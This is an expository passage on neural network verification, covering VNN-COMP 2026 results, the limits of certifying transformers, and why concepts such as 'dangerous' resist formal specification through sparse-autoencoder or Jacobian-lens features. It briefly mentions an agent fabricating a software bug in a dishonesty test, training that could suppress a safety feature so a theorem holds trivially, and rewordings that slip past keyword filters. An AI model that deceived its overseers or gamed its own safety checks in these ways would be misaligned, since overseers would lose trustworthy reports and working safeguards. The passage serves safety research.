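A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.3. For an input a from 0 to 1, the expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 if a is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. A network that adds up the clause terms and one such expression for each variable never returns less than 0, and it returns 0 exactly when its inputs are a solution. So the claim "the output is always positive" is true if and only if the clauses have no solution.

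NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. For the 2026 competition, Edoardo Manino contributed 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them, with less than two minutes allowed per problem.

A single input can show that a trained network violates a property, but a proof that no such input exists may have to cover a vast number of cases. Most computer scientists doubt that a short proof always exists. This limits how much AI can help with network verification, because even the shortest proof may be far too long. Proofs about compilers and kernels, by contrast, grow roughly with the size of the code.

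Katz and colleagues also built a verifier, Reluplex, and tried it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which include the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds. One requirement is that the network must not rank "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. The same group has since replaced Reluplex with Marabou. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task, and Ladner and colleagues list many tasks that the leading tool settled in about two seconds.

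### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the annual contest between neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of tasks in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 tasks in total. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero if it runs out of time.

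The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. These are its results on some of the main sets:

| Task set | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
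| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole main track | | | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

Overall it solved 94% of the tasks. Tiny networks that classify sentences account for almost a third of the tasks, but it still solved 91% of the rest. More than a third of the solved tasks were refutations, which are useful but don't guarantee anything good about a network. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

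VGG-16, an old image classifier, has 138 million parameters, more than the smallest GPT-2. Some of its verification tasks allow only one pixel to change, so the result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. Another set contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, but each has only two inputs and most of its weights are zero, and five tools solved the whole set. The difficulty of a task depends mainly on the number of units left undecided, which grows with the size of the input region.

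*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported successes on networks with up to a million units in more than thirty layers, mostly on image robustness. Verifiers have since become much faster on hard tasks, but the largest set by parameters in the main track is still VGG-16, which dates from 2022. Memory is one practical limit. If a layer has 10,000 units and the image has 150,000 inputs, the layer's linear bounds can need 1.5 billion coefficients for the upper bounds and as many for the lower. At the usual precision, these take 12 gigabytes in total, half the memory of the graphics card that most competitors used. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques for training large models so that several processors can share this load. This allows larger layers but doesn't reduce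 the number of cases to check.

AI has made verifiers easier to build. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks, only 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. But it had the same difficulties as tools that people had refined for years. It proved 111 of 200 properties on the small vision transformers.

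### What has anyone certified about a transformer?

Language models are transformers, a type of network built around attention. An attention layer multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. No finite number of splits makes these operations linear. Interval arithmetic also loses precision quickly on products. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic applied to x · x gives −1 to 1. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose adjustable linear bounds for the products inside attention.

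The competition's two vision transformers are deliberately small, with two or three layers and a simplified version of one standard operation. They sort images into ten classes and get about 60% right. For 123 of 200 images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays the same whenever each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. There is good reason for caution, because the task set leaves out nearly all images with known counterexamples, and a tool that always answered "proved" would also get a perfect score. ACT received ten penalties on other sets and solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 tasks.

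The competition also has an image-generation set that includes vision transformers and has networks of up to 68 million parameters. These networks have only five inputs, four of which control the background conditions, so a proof about them covers a much simpler input region than a proof over thousands of pixels.

Gregory Bonaert and colleagues built DeepT, a certifier for text models, in 2021. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as a way to certify large transformers, but those transformers were sentence classifiers far smaller than today's language models.

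The proofs about actual language models cover only parts of them. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify how closely a simpler replacement network approximates individual layers of GPT-2 and other open models. They treat each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". None of these proofs guarantees anything about the words the model produces.

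GPT-2 and a few other small language models appear to be the largest transformers for which anyone has certified any property, and only one layer at a time. The competition's proofs for whole transformers with thousands of varying inputs cover only models with fewer than 100,000 parameters. Present-day language models are many thousands of times larger than that.

### Robust around chosen inputs

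Most of the image results concern local robustness, the property that a network's answer doesn't change within a stated distance of one given input. For an image x₀ and a distance ε, this means

```
for every x,  if every pixel of x is within ε of x₀,  then  class(x) = class(x₀)
```

Robustness is a popular property to check largely because it is easy to state. The condition "within 2/255 of this photograph" is simple to write as a formula, while nobody can write one for "contains a stop sign". Robustness doesn't require the answer to be right, so a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the network is both right and provably robust.

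Certified accuracy is low even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six of these for the 2026 competition. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of them classifies 85.4% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 60.3% for changes of up to 2/255. It ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on another 14.3%, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 74.6%. For changes of up to 8/255, the same design classifies 57.7% correctly, and 34.6% of all images are certified. Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on this set, but without certificates.

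A certificate for one distance provides no information about a slightly larger one, as *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) stresses. The certificate also covers only the images tested. An attacker can get around it by rotating the picture, putting a sticker on the sign or choosing an untested photograph.

Robustness across all inputs would be more useful than robustness near chosen ones, but it can't require that a tiny change never alters the answer. Any network that gives two different answers has a boundary between them, and a tiny change across that boundary alters the answer. A workable definition needs an exception, such as for inputs on which the network is unsure. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works on global properties of this type. A network can be globally robust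 and still have learned the wrong thing.

The competition's sentence classifiers show how far such a property can be from what people want. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. Marco Casadio and colleagues generated rewordings of each such question and used a language model to turn every rewording into a list of 30 numbers. The property is that the classifier recognises every point in the smallest box containing those lists.

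This box is a rather poor approximation of "all sentences with this meaning", because a new rewording may fall outside it and most points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The verifiers refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, but a refutation gives a point in the box, and there may be no question a user could type that produces that point. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A better verifier could not fix these problems, since α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck already solve every task in the set.

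### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Many verifiers reason about real numbers, while the network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. Jia and Rinard's 2020 attack exploited this difference. In most cases, a margin between the proved bound and the claimed one is enough protection. The proof for the two-unit network establishes y ≤ 1, so rounding would have to add more than 0.5 to make the claim y ≤ 1.5 false. Properties that hold only barely are at risk, and an attacker can search for them.

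The verifier also rounds. If the correct upper bound is 1.50000004, a verifier using 32-bit numbers may store it as 1.5 and wrongly report that it has proved y ≤ 1.5. A verifier can avoid this error by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, is sound for floating-point numbers when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

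Rounding also caused trouble for the competition's organisers. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be correct under the rules. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample must meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required value by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and admit that the verdict on borderline cases can still depend on numerical details of how the network runs.

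### Wrong answers and checked certificates

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. Agate gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94, and α,β-CROWN one. The count includes refutations without a valid counterexample, so not all of these answers are false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

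A clean record is weaker evidence of a tool's soundness than it seems, because nobody knows the right answer to most tasks in advance, and a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench is one of several task sets that try to expose false proofs. It contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual searches miss, and it produced the winner's only penalty.

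The competition counts some answers as proofs even though they were never meant to be. SobolBox samples the network at many points and reports that a property holds if the sampled outputs stay clear of a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". They were still right on all 60 tasks in one set and earned full marks. Two other tools include methods with only probabilistic guarantees. The meaning of "verified" in a results table therefore depends on which tool produced the result.

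The remedy is the one proof assistants use, which is to have the tool produce a certificate that a small program can check. For the two-unit network, call the outputs of the units p and q. A violation would have to satisfy three inequalities:

```
p      ≤  (x + 1)/2
q      ≤  (1 − x)/2
1.5    <  p + q
```

Adding them and cancelling p and q gives 1.5 < 1, a contradiction. The certificate is the instruction "add each of these once". In larger problems it is a list of multipliers, and Farkas's lemma, a result in linear algebra, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. If the verifier had to split the problem into cases, the certificate contains a list of multipliers for each case, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility. The checker can do the arithmetic with exact fractions, so the verifier's rounding errors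 no longer matter.

Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in 2022. Remi Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker for them in Imandra and proved the checker correct. The certificates can be very long, since a proof with a million cases needs a million lists. The competition doesn't yet require them, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. An AI system can now write a competitive verifier in two months. There will probably be more verifiers whose code nobody has read closely, and certificates make it possible to use their results anyway.

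A certificate still proves a property only as the checker interprets it. Until 2026, the competition's standard language for properties had no precise grammar, and each team wrote its own parser. These parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and a type system. It can also express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network, such as monotonicity (a larger input never gives a smaller output). The organisers included 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools refuted all 50.

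## Why do learned representations resist specification?

Monotonicity of the ACAS Xu networks is easy to state because it mentions only numbers. The requirements people have for a chatbot are usually about meaning, for example that it shouldn't help anybody make a weapon. One can write such a requirement in a single line:

```
∀x ( Dangerous(x) → ¬Helps(f(x), x) )
```

Here x ranges over prompts and f(x) is the model's answer. For every prompt, if the prompt is dangerous, the answer doesn't help with it. The logic handles this formula without difficulty. A prompt is a finite string, so Dangerous has type String → bool, Helps has type String → String → bool, and a proof assistant would accept any two functions of those types. But somebody has to write the functions. (A model that refuses every request also satisfies the formula, so a full specification would need a second half about harmless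 prompts.)

### Three ways to define "dangerous"

The simplest definition is a list of words, such as the names of poisons and pathogens. A developer can then make the theorem true with a few lines of ordinary code that return a fixed refusal whenever a listed word appears in the prompt. The proof is easy and doesn't depend on the weights, so it would work even for the largest existing model. But a user can ask for the same help in other words. Ladner and Althoff give the example "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online," in which each word is harmless on its own. Adding "culture" to the list would block harmless questions about opera or office culture, because the word has eight senses in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A user could also avoid the filter by writing "grow" instead.

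A trained classifier can come much closer to human judgement than a list. Let c be a network that returns a number between 0 and 1, and let Dangerous(x) mean c(x) > 0.5. This is a level 4 specification on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. Again a few lines of code make the theorem true, by refusing whenever c(x) > 0.5. This may be a good safety measure, but the proof guarantees only that the system refuses what c flags. If c misses a rewording, the model may help and the theorem still holds. To rule that out, one would have to prove

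```
∀x ( Dangerous(x) → c(x) > 0.5 )
```

where Dangerous has its ordinary meaning, and nobody could define that in the first place. Another network that judges c would need the same theorem about itself. Faster proof search can't end this regress, because what is missing at every stage is a definition.

One might instead look inside the model. A model that gives good answers about pathogens presumably represents somewhere that a question is about pathogens. Researchers call a direction or unit in a network's internal activity a feature if they read it as standing for a concept. Write h(x) for the list of numbers at some layer when the network processes x, and v for the direction of a feature. The definition is then

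```
Dangerous(x)  :=  v · h(x) > θ
```

This is precise, since v and θ are numbers, but whether it means "dangerous" depends on the label attached to v. Another language model usually writes that label by summarising texts on which the feature is active, so the interpretation again depends on an unverified network.

Ladner and Althoff list the eight features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that are most active at the word "culture" in the laboratory sentence. Four have biological labels, such as mold growth and cellular processes. The labels of the other four include copyright and data structures. None of the labels means "dangerous", and the biological features would presumably also be active for a student's harmless question about mold.

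This definition also depends on the system it is supposed to constrain, so unlike a word list, it can change when the model changes. If the feature never becomes active, no prompt counts as dangerous, and the theorem is true because its condition never holds. Training that rewarded a model for satisfying the theorem might simply stop the feature from activating.

### Vectors without names

A proof about the maximum program can refer to m because the program's author decided what m stands for. GPT-2 passes 768 real numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) from each layer to the next, and no author decided what any of them should stand for. Their type is ℝ⁷⁶⁸ at every layer, so a shape checker can confirm that there are 768 numbers but not what each one represents.

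Often the individual numbers could have been quite different without any effect on the network's behaviour. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights A and then by another table B. Take any rotation R, and replace A with RA and B with BR⁻¹. Then

```
(B R⁻¹)(R A) x  =  B A x
```

Each input still gives the same output, but the numbers in between have changed. Functions like ReLU, which act on each number separately, limit how freely these numbers can change without affecting the output, and give individual units some significance. The main channel between a language model's layers mostly lacks such functions.

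A rescaling formula closed the embedding gap for the crosswind controller, but nobody has such a formula for layer 6 of GPT-2.

### Several concepts in one unit

Individual units often respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a unit that may respond to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, depending on context. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't at right angles.

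*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions. Suppose their directions are 120° apart:

```
red = (1, 0)     green = (−1/2, √3/2)     blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)
```

The reading for each colour is the dot product of the vector with that colour's direction, or zero if the product is negative. The vector for pure red correctly gives readings of 1 for red and 0 for green and blue. Red and green together add up to (1/2, √3/2), which gives readings of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so red and green each appear at half strength. All three colours add up to (0, 0), the same vector as no colour at all. The first of the vector's two numbers responds to all three colours.

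*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies small networks that must store five features in two dimensions. If many features are present at once, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is rare enough, the network keeps all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, but with some interference between them.

The arrangement works well on average because rare features seldom occur together. But a specification must hold for every input, including prompts where they do, and an attacker can search for those prompts. The test "red reading above 0.75" is always right when at most one colour is present at full strength, but it misses red in every equal mixture of red and green. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.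 Requests for help with weapons are rare in ordinary text, so training may give them a direction that a specification can't rely on.

A unit with several meanings is not proof of superposition, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, because a rotation can also produce such units. For example, if a layer has two dimensions and two features at right angles to each other, but both lie at 45° to the axes, each unit responds to both features even though two dimensions are enough to give each feature its own unit. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the same distinction, and traces the idea of units with several meanings to as early as 1981, in work by Geoffrey Hinton. The survey attributes superposition to architectures that permit it and doesn't consider it inevitable, so developers might be able to prevent it by changing the architecture.

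### A vocabulary that depends on the random seed

For existing models, the usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder. This is a kind of replacement network, a simpler network trained to imitate part of a model so that people can read its features. It turns a layer's vector h into a much longer list z and then rebuilds h from z:

```
z  =  σ(W₁ h + b₁)
h  ≈  W₂ z + b₂
```

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. The autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff examined for GPT-2 has 24,576 features for the 768 numbers in h. It is trained to reconstruct h accurately with few active features, and researchers hope each feature will then stand for one concept.

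If sparse autoencoders worked perfectly, their features would give specifications a vocabulary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features for a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. A specification that mentions feature 11,863 may therefore refer to a feature with no counterpart in the next run. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger autoencoders contain features that smaller ones miss, but that many of the larger autoencoders' features are combinations of simpler ones. Neither size therefore gives a complete list of basic concepts.

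More recent work is less discouraging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with an eighth as many features as the one for Llama. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Many features came back nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the layer and predict the next token, and removing them did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to spelling and punctuation. Together they covered much the same region of the layer's activity in every run, and the autoencoders differed only in how they divided it into features.

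A specification could thus use only stable features. However, Gerasimov and colleagues count two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45°. With features that far apart, one's activation could easily exceed a threshold θ when the other's does not. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends separately testing whether removing each feature has the same effect on the output. In the image model DINOv2, more matched pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

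A convincing label is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ladner and Althoff cite a finding that automatic labels for autoencoders score about as well when the underlying network has random weights as when it has been trained.

### Which features survive a paraphrase?

A feature that defines "dangerous" should at least stay active when a user rewords the request. Ladner and Althoff tested whether features do this in five open models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Gemma 2 2B with 2.6 billion. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia text and kept 200 of them for the final tests. To make the test hard, they picked the word with the most WordNet senses in each sentence. They reworded the text before that word in three ways. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces all the content words, and in a major one, a language model rephrases the text.

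At each layer, they recorded the activity at the chosen word for all the paraphrases and took the smallest box that contains the results. They then searched the box for a point where the 20 most active features differ as much as possible from the original 20. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either, so if 10 of the 20 survive, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. These are the overlaps for the autoencoders, averaged over layers:

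| Model | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means that about 5 of the 20 features remain. In the sentence about culturing a sample, the search found a point where all four biological features had dropped out of the top eight, even though the box came from swaps as harmless as replacing "someone" with "somebody".

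But such a point may not correspond to any sentence, and the same is true of points in the boxes for the competition's sentence classifiers. Real paraphrases probably preserve more features than the table suggests.

Stable features would be worthless if they didn't describe the model. An autoencoder that always displayed the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the gap between GPT-2 and its autoencoder. They looked for the smallest δ for which a verifier could prove

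```
for every h in the box,  every entry of  h − autoencoder(h)  is between −δ and δ
```

At layer 1, the verifier typically proved a δ below 1. This is a modest result, because paraphrases change the model's own activity by similar amounts. The gap widened in later layers. Searches for bad points also found larger differences there, so a loose verifier can't fully explain the widening.

Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with a loss that accounts for the whole box reduced the proved gap by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features per input from 74 to 14, though the new autoencoder rebuilt the original sentences slightly less accurately. Retraining hardly improved the stability of the features. The verifier could prove only that 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

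Suppose people look only at the top two features. A feature is certain to stay in the top two if at most one other feature can match its lowest strength. If, within the box, the strength of A ranges from 4 to 6, B from 2 to 5 and C from 1 to 3, only B can match A's lowest value, so A is certain to stay. Both A and C can exceed B's lowest value, so B might drop out. The rule is cautious, because B may never be at its weakest where C is at its strongest. Some of the other 17 or 18 features may therefore stay in the top group throughout the box without the verifier being able to prove it.

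Ladner and Althoff note that the model itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If a synonym changes what the model computes, its features should change too, and a faithful autoencoder should show this. Some of the instability therefore comes from the model rather than the autoencoder, but a specification still can't define "dangerous" with a feature that disappears when a user picks a synonym.

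The proofs cover one layer at a time and each box comes from recorded activity, so no theorem connects the box at layer 6 with what a user types. Joining the proofs would require everything that can come out of one layer to fit into the next layer's box, but at layer 6 of GPT-2 the box is about five times too small. Larger boxes quickly make the bounds useless. In a related test on the original layer 6 autoencoder, letting every number vary by 0.5 instead of 0.1 raised the median proved gap from about 320 to 51,200.

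### Representations that people can read and change

Some internal representations are much more dependable than this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activity at one token alters the last layer there and at later tokens. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix J. The model already has a table U that turns the last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so apart from some rescaling, the lens computes

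```
scores  =  U J h
```

This gives every token a direction. The direction for "spider", on average, makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. Its label follows from this definition, whereas an autoencoder feature's label is a summary someone wrote.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" ranked high in the lens even though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

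The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" direction just contains some of the answer "8". Swapping the animals took effect at clearly earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs.

The lens also revealed things relevant to safety. When Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, the lens's top words included "fake" and "injection", but the model's reply didn't mention the results. According to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated part of the work on an open-weight model.

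This is far better evidence than a plausible label, because the experimenters predicted how the answer would change and were usually right. Still, the swap failed for about 30% of questions, and a theorem that starts with "for every x" cannot have exceptions.

### One concept in several places

The same experiments suggest that a network may represent one concept in several ways. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. When they asked the model to name something it was thinking of, swapping the lens part for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

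The lens part largely controls what the model reports, but other behaviour doesn't depend on it. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish while the experimenters replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A specification covering only the lens directions would miss whatever the model relies on to continue the text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way, and they don't claim that monitoring these directions is sufficient.

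The lens output also changes with the task. One passage had lines of about 46 characters. When the model had to continue the passage, it broke its own lines at about the right width, but the lens showed no numbers. When it had to give the number of characters, the lens showed numbers at twenty places in the prompt. A predicate based on the lens could therefore be true or false of the same text depending on the task.

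Further training can change the representations again. After the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, concepts such as safety concerns appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message. Gurnee and colleagues also trained Haiku 4.5 to explain ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" then became more active during ordinary tasks, and in a test where an agent had fabricated a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. This is a promising way to improve behaviour, but a theorem that contains v and θ from before the training no longer describes the model. One can compute new directions, but must then establish again what they mean. The crosswind controller didn't have this problem, because ψ is about distances on a road, which mean the same after retraining.

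### What a specification would still need

Suppose researchers found a direction v that looked right for "dangerous". A developer could add code that refuses whenever v · h(x) > θ and otherwise returns the answer m(x) of the original model. The theorem from the beginning then follows from this one:

```
∀x ( Dangerous(x) ∧ Helps(m(x), x)  →  v · h(x) > θ )
```

This means that the model never helps with a dangerous request unless the feature is active. An advantage of looking inside the model is that this requirement is weaker than the corresponding one for a separate classifier, which has to flag every dangerous prompt. If someone disguises a request so well that even the model can't understand it, the feature can stay inactive without causing harm.

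The formula still contains Dangerous and Helps in their ordinary meanings. People can label a sample of prompts and answers and count the exceptions, but Bagnall and Stewart's bound doesn't extend that count to prompts chosen by an attacker. People also disagree about which requests to label dangerous. Better proof search, or shorter proofs based on an understanding of how the network works, could help with the parts of the problem that mention only weights and activity, but neither would define Dangerous or Helps.

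The direction v would also have to capture more than a topic. The questions "How do I stop my neighbour from poisoning the well?" and "How do I poison the well before my neighbour stops me?" involve the same concepts, but only the second is dangerous. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives a "bag of concepts" without showing who does what to whom, and that it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. A logical specification would express the difference between the questions with a relation such as Poisons(user, well), but nobody can yet read such relations from the lens.

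Removing a feature and testing whether the model loses an ability can provide some evidence that the model needs the feature in order to help. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model stayed about as good at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text is positive or negative. They have no way to predict whether a new task will depend on those directions. For the theorem to hold, every way of giving dangerous help would have to depend on the feature.

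## Can reverse engineering make a trained network provable?

Showing that every way of producing an answer depends on one feature requires knowing how the network computes its answers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out from the weights. Where it succeeds, it should also make proofs shorter. For example, the small network r(a − b) + r(b) returns the larger of two whole numbers. Someone who doesn't know how it works can still verify this for numbers from 0 to 63 by running it on all 4,096 pairs. But noticing that it adds to b the amount, if any, by which a exceeds b leads to a two-line proof that covers whole numbers of any size.

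Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on networks whose weights were learned rather than set by hand. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention layer and about 8,300 weights, and on average they get 99.92% of sequences right. The task has only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so the team could try them all and compare every bound they proved with the model's true accuracy.

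### A proof that doesn't trust the explanation

The property they proved is a lower bound on accuracy, with all sequences counted equally. Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number is never too high, whatever the weights are:

```
for all weights W,    C(W)  ≤  accuracy(W)
```

People have to prove this only once. Running C on a particular network then gives a bound for it, and the record of the run completes the proof. The proof's length is therefore roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

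A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but useless lower bound on the network's accuracy, while one that tries every input returns the exact accuracy but takes an enormous number of steps. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies, nearly all of them between these extremes, and most use an explanation of how the network works to save steps. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still valid but comes out low, so the quality of the bound measures the quality of the explanation.

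### How the networks find the largest number

The attention layer scores each of the four numbers and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The score rises by about 1.24 for each step in size. Because the shares depend exponentially on the scores, each number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one step smaller. The order of the sequence hardly matters, and neither does the last number, where the network gives its answer.

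A copying circuit then raises each number's output score in proportion to that number's share. A number with a full share raises its own score by about 22 more than it raises the score of a typical other number. A direct path from the last number to the output also contributes, but usually only about 2.5.

On [20, 53, 7, 50], 53 gets about 98% of the share and wins easily. The sequence [52, 53, 52, 52] is much harder, because 53 gets only about 53% and the three copies of 52 split the other 47%. On these average figures, 53 leads by only about 1.5, which the direct path could cancel. The copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

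### Three proofs of different lengths

These are the average results for three of the strategies:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers. Suppose the largest number and the last number are fixed, and the other two are x and y. If one ignores the order of the sequence and multiplies through by a positive factor, the lead of the right answer over any particular wrong answer has the form

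```
L(x, y)  =  A + h(x) + h(y)
```

because each number makes its own separate contribution to the attention layer's output. It follows that L(x, y) is the average of L(x, x) and L(y, y). If the network is right when both free numbers are x, and also when both are y, it must be right when one is x and the other is y. That leaves at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, with a few arrangements of each. The proof also computes the attention and copying tables once and reuses them.

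The proof loses some accuracy because it assumes the worst order for each combination and counts a mixed sequence as wrong whenever one of the simpler sequences fails. If L(x, x) is −1 and L(y, y) is 5, then L(x, y) is 2 and the network is right, but the proof still counts the sequence as wrong.

Checking every combination of three numbers would take cubic time, so the sub-cubic proof relies on more of the explanation. A number five below the maximum gets less than 1/480 of the maximum's share, so the copying circuit's effect on it hardly matters. The proof therefore groups all numbers far enough below the maximum and assumes the worst copying found for any of them. It also assumes the worst contribution from the direct path, without checking whether the two worst cases can occur together.

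Choosing the worst cases separately can give a very loose bound. For example, let f = 10y and g = −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is never below −1, but adding their separate minimums gives 0 − 11 = −11. Moving the average part of g, −10y, to f before taking the minimums gives the correct bound of −1. This requires knowing which part of g varies with y, and reverse engineering provides that knowledge. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%.

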